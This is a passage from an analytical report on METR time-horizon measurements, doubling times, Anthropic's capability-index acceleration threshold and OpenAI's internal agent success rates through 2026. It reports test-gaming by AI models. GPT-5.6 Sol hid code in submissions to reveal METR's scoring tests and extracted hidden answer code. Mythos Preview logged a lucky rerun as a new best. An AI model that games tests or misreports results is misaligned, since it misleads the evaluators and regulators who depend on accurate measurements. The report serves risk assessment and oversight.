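| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6.5 hours (before correction) | |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours |

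By METR's standard scoring, the forecast held easily. The public models METR had measured by April had time horizons less than half the forecast's upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. This is only mild evidence that METR's method works, because a bound of 100 hours would have held too, and a well-calibrated 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40. METR also made the forecast on TH1 but measured the later models on TH1.1, so part of the measured growth may come from the change of tasks.

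From the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, a seven-month doubling time predicts a public model with a horizon of 4.4 hours in mid-April, and a four-month doubling time predicts 6.4 hours. The actual central estimates were about 6 hours, closer to the four-month trend. But almost all of the growth came in the three weeks between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's measured horizons then barely changed for months. The doubling time up to METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol is three and a half months measured from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but seven months measured from GPT-5.2. The rate depends on the starting model, as it did for the models of 2024, but the difference hardly mattered for METR's purpose.

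GPT-5.6 Sol is the fairest test of the forecast. METR's bound was for models that OpenAI might have had in-house in April, and such models would reach the public in June if the lead was 60 days, as METR assumed. METR (2026) reported a horizon of 11.3 hours by its standard method, just below the bound, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the estimate became 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.

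METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by about 40%, but it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's more than twentyfold, far more than the horizon could plausibly grow in six months.

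METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In November it had used the trend to estimate what might come after a model it had measured, but by June it was using the trend to help judge a model it could not measure well. This is a much weaker argument, because the trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it. Only the other benchmarks could show that, and METR got those scores from OpenAI, the model's developer.

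The November bound covered only OpenAI and would have been a poor guide to other companies. In February 2026, METR reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, already above the April bound, and later corrected it to about 12 hours. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. Dangerous acceleration at any one developer would matter, so a safety argument of this kind has to cover all the leading developers. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) proposed regular risk assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into one for the industry.

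OpenAI passed a 20-hour time horizon within about a year of the report. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks on METR's new suite that take a person about a working week. This makes it possible to check METR's judgement that a 20-hour horizon is too short for a tenfold speed-up, although the best available estimate of acceleration is for Anthropic. METR's study of that company found that AI might be doubling the rate of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That estimate is consistent with METR's judgement but doesn't confirm it, because it covers overall progress rather than the speed of researchers.

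## Models beyond the longest tasks, and METR's suite of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models could complete most of METR's longest tasks. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The suite was close to saturation, where models complete nearly all the tasks and a better model has little room to score higher.

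Opus 4.6's interval spans 3.6 doublings, which would take almost 16 months at TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days. The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year at the same rate. A regulator with such a rough estimate of a model's horizon couldn't tell whether progress over the previous few months had been fast or slow.

When METR added Mythos Preview, it listed recent models that had no published horizon, including strong ones such as Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, but it also publishes only estimates it is confident in, and a saturated suite produces fewer of these for the strongest models. If those models are missing, the trend line will tend to look too flat.

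### Why the intervals widened

Few of TH1.1's 228 tasks are long enough to test a model with a 12-hour horizon. Cotra counted 19 that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and never solved the other five.

A simplified example shows how little 19 tasks can reveal. Suppose each takes a person 12 hours, and success falls with task length at the typical slope of METR's curves. The expected number of successes rises slowly with the model's horizon:

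| Model's 50% horizon | Chance of success on a 12-hour task | Expected successes out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 9.5 |
| 24 hours | 65% | 12.3 |
| 48 hours | 77% | 14.6 |
| 96 hours | 86% | 16.3 |

The first doubling adds about three successes, and the third adds fewer than two. Chance in METR's selection of tasks would typically change the count by about two either way, so a model with a 12-hour horizon could easily score as well as one with a 24-hour horizon.

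The uncertainty is also lopsided. Opus 4.6's interval extends a factor of 2.3 below the central estimate and a factor of 5.5 above it. Its successes on the many shorter tasks rule out a very low horizon, but the only evidence against a very high one is a handful of failures on long tasks. When a bootstrap sample leaves out several of those failures, the estimated horizon rises sharply.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR typically had about four people attempt each task. But Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks (about 66), many of them long, had no usable timings, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. If experts guessed twice the true length for every task above eight hours, their estimates would inflate Opus 4.6's horizon considerably but barely change GPT-4's. METR's intervals don't account for such errors because, as ErnestScribbler points out, its original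 analysis treats each human time as exactly known.

Better statistics can help a little. METR normally fits a separate slope for each model, so a few odd results can distort the slope of a model near the top of the range. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of this method, first tried by METR, in which all models share one slope. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than the usual method on 11 of 12 measures. It should also prevent odd results like the fall in Opus 4.6's horizon when METR changed the model's failures on short tasks to successes. But the shared slope comes mostly from weaker models on shorter tasks, and a model that solved every task would still have no finite horizon.

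### A forecast overtaken within weeks

A nearly saturated task suite can still show that a model has passed a given level. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 came out in February. By 5 March, Cotra had joined METR and considered the forecast much too conservative.

Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach 32 hours in December if it doubled every seven months, and 68 hours if it doubled every four. Starting from the bottom of the confidence interval, it would reach 14 or 30 hours. The January forecast could therefore still have been right if Opus 4.6's true horizon was well below METR's central estimate. Cotra thought this implausible, partly because the model could sometimes solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks, and partly because agents had written a web browser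 and a C compiler and ported a large game outside the suite. The results had flaws, but each project would have taken a person weeks or months.

Those projects had unusually precise specifications. Cotra estimated that agents' horizon on such work was already above 100 hours, roughly eight times the estimate for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling time of about 3.3 months.

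The evidence was good enough to reject 24 hours as a median forecast, but it was much weaker support for any particular doubling time, because the starting point of 12 hours could have been wrong by a factor of two or more. Forecasters can raise a forecast based on a lower bound, but calculating an acceleration ratio requires reliable estimates at both the start and the end.

### Whether a month of work is one task

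Longer tasks may not fully solve the problem. Cotra doubts that the time horizon still makes sense for work lasting several weeks, because longer projects are easier to divide among people. Several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last, and a simple browser game that takes a day is only slightly easier to divide. A month-long project often benefits from a design document and separate pieces of work, and companies nearly always split projects that take years of labour among a team.

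METR already counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, many projects that take months could be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Its horizon, measured in human working time, would grow enormously without much further improvement in the model.

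Cotra doubts this would fully work. Team members benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written instructions don't capture, and it might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding. But AI agents are cheap and can write far more documentation than people would have the patience for, so the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

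One of Cotra's METR colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. This could change the doubling time a great deal. Suppose a model's horizon rises from 40 hours to 1,000 hours of one person's work, and a team could finish the 1,000-hour project in 200 hours but couldn't speed up the 40-hour one. The model has gained 4.6 doublings in individual time but only 2.3 in team time, so its doubling time is twice as long on the team scale. A regulator could therefore see a twofold acceleration in individual time that doesn't appear in team time.

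### Building TH2

Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's whole first study used 2,529 hours of human attempts. Two attempts per task is fewer than METR's usual four. People also often fail long tasks, so getting two successful times for each would cost even more.

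These costs grow with the horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, and the same number of tasks near the best model's level then takes ten times as many hours of human work. Timing someone on a six-month project also takes six months, however much money is available, and at that rate the best horizon would more than triple in the meantime.

METR responded with TH2, its task suite of November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in its original suite, along with more open-ended ones. With the combined tasks, METR could again compare leading models. For the longest tasks, though, the scale now depends on how well METR can estimate the length of work without watching people do all of it.

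Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2. Fitting one trend line to both suites assumes that an hour of human work means the same thing in each. Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon only relative to a particular population of tasks, and they recommend publishing diagnostic plots with it, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included time-horizon diagnostics and robustness checks with their results.

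TH2 could bias the trend in either direction. If METR overestimated the length of the new tasks, recent models' horizons are too high and the doubling time is too short. If open-ended tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, including more of them would lower recent horizons and lengthen the doubling time.

Over three years, horizons double 10 times at a doubling time of 3.6 months and 8.4 times at TH1.1's 4.3 months, a difference of 1.6 doublings, or a factor of about three. If the trend were estimated from the first and last models alone, overestimating the newest model's horizon threefold would be enough to make a 4.3-month doubling time look like 3.6 months. Random errors in METR's estimates of task length would largely average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would not.

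### Comparing 3.6 months with earlier rates

The new doubling time of 3.6 months gives an acceleration ratio of about 1.9 against the original seven-month trend, about 1.2 against TH1.1's 4.3 months, and about 1.1 against the four-month fit to recent models. The first ratio nearly meets a twofold threshold, but the other two clearly miss it.

Other published rates widen the range further. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the trend on TH1.1, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so by this estimate the recent growth rate had not changed by November.

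| Reference rate | Doubling time | Ratio, if horizons now double every 3.6 months | Doubling time needed for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 2019 to early 2025, TH1 | 7.0 months | 1.9 | 3.5 months |
| Models since 2023, TH1 | 5.4 months | 1.5 | 2.7 months |
| Models since 2023, TH1.1 | 4.3 months | 1.2 | 2.2 months |
| Four-month fit to recent models | 4.0 months | 1.1 | 2.0 months |
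| Recent growth on TH1.1, *METR Time Horizons* | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 1.8 months |
| 2024 models, METR's first study | 3.4 months | 0.95 | 1.7 months |

Against the seven-month reference, the new doubling time of 3.6 months would have to fall by only another three days to meet a twofold threshold. If the doubling time is measured over three years, raising the newest model's horizon by about 22% would be enough. METR's March correction had changed some horizons by almost as much, so an ordinary revision could determine whether the threshold is met. The seven-month figure is also uncertain, and its confidence interval gives ratios from 1.6 to 2.3 even if the new figure is exact.

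The seven-month rate has the best claim to be the reference for a threshold like Anthropic's, which compares current progress with a period when AI contributed little to research. But most of the acceleration since then came too early for AI to explain it. The ratio of 1.9 is the product of two changes:

7/3.6 = (7/4.3) × (4.3/3.6) ≈ 1.63 × 1.19

The first factor compares the long-run trend with TH1.1's trend for models since 2023, and accounts for about three quarters of the total ratio of 1.9 on a logarithmic scale. New training methods probably explain much of this factor, and the change of tasks some of the rest. Only the second factor, a gain of about 19%, compares the November estimate with the rate METR had already measured in January. Even that gain could come from more computing power, better training or the new tasks, so the ratio is poor evidence that AI had nearly doubled the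 speed of research.

A ratio of 1.2 could also understate how much progress has recently sped up, because the two trends share many of the same models and a line fitted to several years of data responds slowly to a change at the end. Suppose METR fitted a line to models released evenly over three years. If horizons doubled every 4.3 months for the first 26 months and twice as fast for the last ten, the fitted doubling time would be about 3.6 months. The ratio calculated from the two fitted lines would be only 1.2, even though progress had doubled in speed. Fitting a separate line to the last ten months would show the change sooner, but with few models and wide confidence intervals, it could also show a change that never happened.

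*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of developers' spending on computing power. The new estimate from November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no sign of that slowdown. Research automation could have made up for diminishing returns from training, or the returns may have lasted longer than expected, but the doubling time would be the same either way.

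### Tests of judgement

Faster growth on tasks that a program can score may be weak evidence of progress on the parts of research that need judgement, such as choosing what to study. Success in those parts is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, which makes reinforcement learning harder to use. In earlier work, METR also found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

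Kinniment and colleagues therefore tested judgement separately. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is real AI research work, and METR's researchers, who do this work for a living, scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

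However, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are consistent with the lack of useful designs if METR's bar is lower than the standard for work its staff would use, because a model could then clear the bar without saving the researchers any time.

Two grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, because nobody knows how much a model has to improve to move from one grade to the next, or whether later judges would apply the same standard. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

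The weak results on judgement are consistent with evidence from inside AI companies. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that horizons predicted from a capability index far exceeded those on company work. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, a threshold based on METR's 3.6-month figure could be met while researchers still have to choose the questions and assess the answers.

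## Anthropic's twofold threshold, measured with a capability index

Anthropic checks its twofold threshold with a capability index rather than task horizons. The index is a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks, and Anthropic compares how fast the best score is rising now with how fast it rose before. METR spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026 and put the ratio of the two rates at about 1.9. Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold also depends on the reference period chosen and on what caused the change.

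### The wording of the threshold

To meet the threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, current progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, so one exceptional model can't raise the reference rate. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

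It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity. The trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, which suits an early warning, but Anthropic doesn't say how large a share counts as substantial.

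Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must get a full external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers from its models. It also plans to log all its critical AI development work and to fund unusually ambitious security research. It recommends that any developer that crosses the threshold show that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use the developer's models, or stolen copies of them, to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

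### How the index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones.

The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

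score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 0.2, a model with a capability of 147 should score 80% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 17% on one of difficulty 155. A model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 17% would also get a capability of 147. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests.

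The curve resembles METR's, but the index estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, so nobody has to time people on the tasks. The drawback is that points on the index, unlike hours of human work, have no meaning outside it.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores of its best models against time and leaves out any model that didn't beat its predecessors. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits one line before it and another after it, and calculates

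slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

This is the acceleration ratio for the index. Shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change it, which was useful because Anthropic at first anchored its scale to the wrong one of two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But using the ratio means assuming that a one-point gain near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one near the bottom.

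Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration caused by AI, since AI can't be making capabilities improve faster if they aren't improving faster. If they are, Anthropic still has to find out why.

### The bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as a breakpoint and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Mythos Preview is the only model after the latest breakpoint, so its score alone determines the later slope in that case. That score was unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic was more worried about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the score.

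The ratio alone would have put Anthropic close to a twofold threshold in April, or well past it. Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They said they had made those advances without much help from the AI of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

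Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Anthropic also looked into early reports that the model had made major discoveries and found that its contributions were smaller than first reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

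Anthropic also pointed out that any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it is also a weakness of the measure, because if Mythos Preview was speeding up research, the effect would not appear in the index until Anthropic had trained its successors.

### From index points to hours

METR's suite at the time was too easy to measure Mythos Preview's horizon well. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis by a statistical consultant, estimated it from the index instead. Anthropic had published its scores only as a chart, so the consultant read the values off the chart and fitted a straight line between them and the logarithm of METR's horizons:

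log₂ H = c + bA

H is the horizon, A is the AECI score, and c and b are fitted constants. For the 50% horizon, the line explained more than 99% of the variation. It predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. The predicted 80% horizons were 5.5 and 2.6 hours.

METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include both 40.3 hours and much lower values. The suite couldn't have confirmed the prediction, because its longest task takes 30 hours.

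The same equation shows why a straight line on the index matches exponential growth in the horizon. If the index rises by s points a month from a starting score A₀, then after t months

log₂ H = c + bA₀ + bst

The logarithm of the horizon rises by bs a month, so the horizon doubles every 1/(bs) months. If s doubles and b stays the same, the doubling time halves. The slope ratio on the index and the acceleration ratio for horizons should then be equal.

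The close fit supports this less than it appears to. Both the index and the horizon rose fairly steadily over the same period, and two series that do so nearly always correlate strongly, even if neither would predict a sudden change in the other. The match also results partly from how the two measures are calculated. Fithian used a similar method to estimate ability from METR's own tasks, and those estimates matched the horizons almost perfectly too. The prediction for Mythos Preview also extends the line well beyond the horizons METR had measured reliably.

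Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview, but its predicted horizon was less than half as long. The gap was 1.1 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days. Opus 4.7 was roughly on the old trend, since two to three months of growth at that rate would take Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 17 and 19 hours.

Anthropic's slope ratio doesn't reflect such a result, because the calculation excludes models that don't beat the previous best. Excluding them is reasonable for tracking the most capable model, but a return to the old trend then shows up only as a delay before the next record.

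### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this because models were saturating its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed even more doubt in the private version of the Risk Report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

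METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

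METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

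When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Scores that are too low just before a breakpoint flatten the earlier line and steepen the later one, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. If the difference is instead due to benchmark tuning, 1.4 may be the misleading ratio. The policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" but doesn't specify whether that means Anthropic's models or all developers' models. If it covers all developers, a ratio of 1.4 would be well short of a doubling.

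METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

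Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The remaining evidence is mixed. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Hiring wouldn't count as automation under the policy. A third researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

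Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's disclosure of all this counts in its favour, but readers must take much of the assessment on trust, and these complications make that harder.

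### One jump or a faster trend

The data from Anthropic's public models could have a simpler explanation: Mythos Preview was a single jump, and the pace was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public data allow this explanation but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule it out. Adding those models raised the ratio from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. One of them was an early version of Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) had separately judged a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

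A jump and a faster trend leave different traces over time. Suppose the index rises by s points a year throughout, apart from a single jump of J points just after the breakpoint. If we draw the later line from the breakpoint to a model t years later, the slope ratio is

1 + J/(st)

On METR's chart, the later trend rises by about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 puts the earlier trend at about 15 points a year. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is nearly five months of progress at that earlier rate, or about 6 points. With an earlier slope of s = 15 and a jump of J = 6, the slope ratio is 3.4 after two months, 1.8 after six months and 1.4 after a year. Anthropic's high readings in April are therefore what a jump would produce. By October 2026, a year after METR's breakpoint, a jump alone should have given a ratio of about 1.4. METR's 1.9 is clearly higher than that, but the bottom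 of its confidence interval, 1.5, is not.

A jump combined with a steeper slope fits better than a jump alone. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guessed that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace. A jump at Mythos Preview is plausible because the Mythos models are larger than the Opus models. But the chart has too few models after the break to determine both the size of a jump and the slope that followed.

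Epoch AI had found a similar pattern in April 2026, when it compared eight growth curves for its own index and for METR's horizons and found that progress had sped up on both. Around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the data fitted a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep, though Epoch couldn't determine the new growth rate precisely. It was also careful about release dates, because a developer that releases models more often can seem to progress faster even at the same underlying pace. Adding unreleased models to a chart of public ones could cause the same problem.

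### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, described the model's effect on internal research as in line with current trends. In early November, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold.

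Cotra (2026) had reached the same conclusion on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's public report and the wording of the policy. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. The conclusion is reasonable, especially since an expected doubling is enough. A ratio of 1.9 with an interval up to 2.8 makes a doubling quite likely, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

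The reference rate is a weak point in the argument. METR compared current progress with the average over 19 months, but the policy refers to the fastest extended rate. If three generations within that period had improved 15% faster than the average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.65. The human advances behind Mythos Preview could also raise the reference rate if they drove fast progress over three generations, but Anthropic says they explain the progress of only one generation.

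The share of the doubling that AI has to explain is just as important. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. This is nearly the speed-up AI would provide if it accounted for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In April, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic said it cared about AI's own contribution and not the company's overall pace, and it tested for a doubling caused by AI, which a speed-up of 1.7 would not meet. The July wording requires overall progress to double and AI to be a substantial part of the cause, so the same estimates could meet the threshold.

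### How the index compares with the horizon

If the regression still holds, each slope ratio implies a doubling time for task horizons. On TH1, the horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 5.5 doublings in about 21 months, or one every 3.8 months, over nearly the same period as METR's reference for the index.

| Estimate | Acceleration ratio | Implied doubling time |
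|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest result from other analyses | 1.1 | 3.5 months |
| dprkay, jump and faster trend | 1.63 | 2.3 months |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | 2.0 months |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 1.9 months |
| METR, highest result from other analyses | 2.9 | 1.3 months |

These doubling times are all shorter than the 3.6 months that METR measured in November, but that figure covers every developer. An industry-wide ratio of 1.4 would shorten TH1.1's doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.1. The rest of the difference could easily come from fitting one line through several years of models, which understates a recent change. The two measures therefore don't clearly disagree.

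METR could test this more directly by measuring the time horizon of Anthropic's newest model. A year of growth from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours would give roughly 45 hours at the old rate and 320 hours at a doubling time of two months. These differ by a factor of seven, so even a fairly rough measurement would be enough to tell them apart, provided METR's estimates for tasks lasting several weeks were sound.

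The index has the advantage that no single suite limits it. When models saturate one benchmark, Anthropic can add a harder one and link it to the rest through models that have taken both, without paying people to spend weeks on the tasks. But somebody still has to build the harder benchmarks. Anthropic already had few at Mythos Preview's level in April, and METR found its benchmarks increasingly saturated in the autumn. dprkay also suggests that developers and benchmark designers may respond to each other in a way that tends to produce straight lines on the index. If so, the index could hide an acceleration.

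Outsiders can apply the same method to public benchmark scores, but they can't reproduce the AECI or include unreleased models. Including those models raised METR's ratio. A regulator relying on public data would probably have seen the acceleration later and found it easier to explain as a single jump.

The result on the index depends on the choice of breakpoint, just as the result for horizons depends on the choice of starting model. The choice of breakpoint more than doubled Anthropic's ratio in April, so a regulator would have to fix it in advance too. Neither measure shows what caused a change. METR needed interviews, records of computing power and evidence it couldn't publish to estimate AI's share, and would have needed the same evidence if it had started from a doubling time.

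Both measures also depend mostly on well-specified tasks whose answers a program can check. METR limited its conclusion to such tasks. Naam found a gap between predicted horizons and those on company work, and Anthropic saw a similar one with Mythos Preview. The model beat the best human results on Anthropic's automated research tasks, but in daily use it didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. In one session, after improving a program's speed, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

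## Task lengths on real research work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has measured the gap between test results and daily use. In October 2026, its agents completed without human intervention 46% of the research tasks that staff delegated to them and that would take a person two to four hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week on METR's new suite. If work inside a company is the better guide to research acceleration, a regulator might do well to track performance on that work instead of on a benchmark.

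### How OpenAI scored delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) covers requests to coding agents from members of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of how each task turned out, and grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a human. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its chart of success over time also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

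METR pays people to attempt its tasks, whereas OpenAI's human times are all estimates. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably favours well-defined tasks, because a working program is clear evidence of success, while work on a vague research question often produces no such evidence.

Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

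OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, uses a stricter measure, success without any intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work made an even larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

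OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim can be consistent with the rates above because the definition allows for human help and sets no success rate. This looser standard is in some ways more relevant to research speed, since an agent that finishes a six-hour task after one short correction saves almost as much time as one that finishes it alone.

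### A horizon from two success rates

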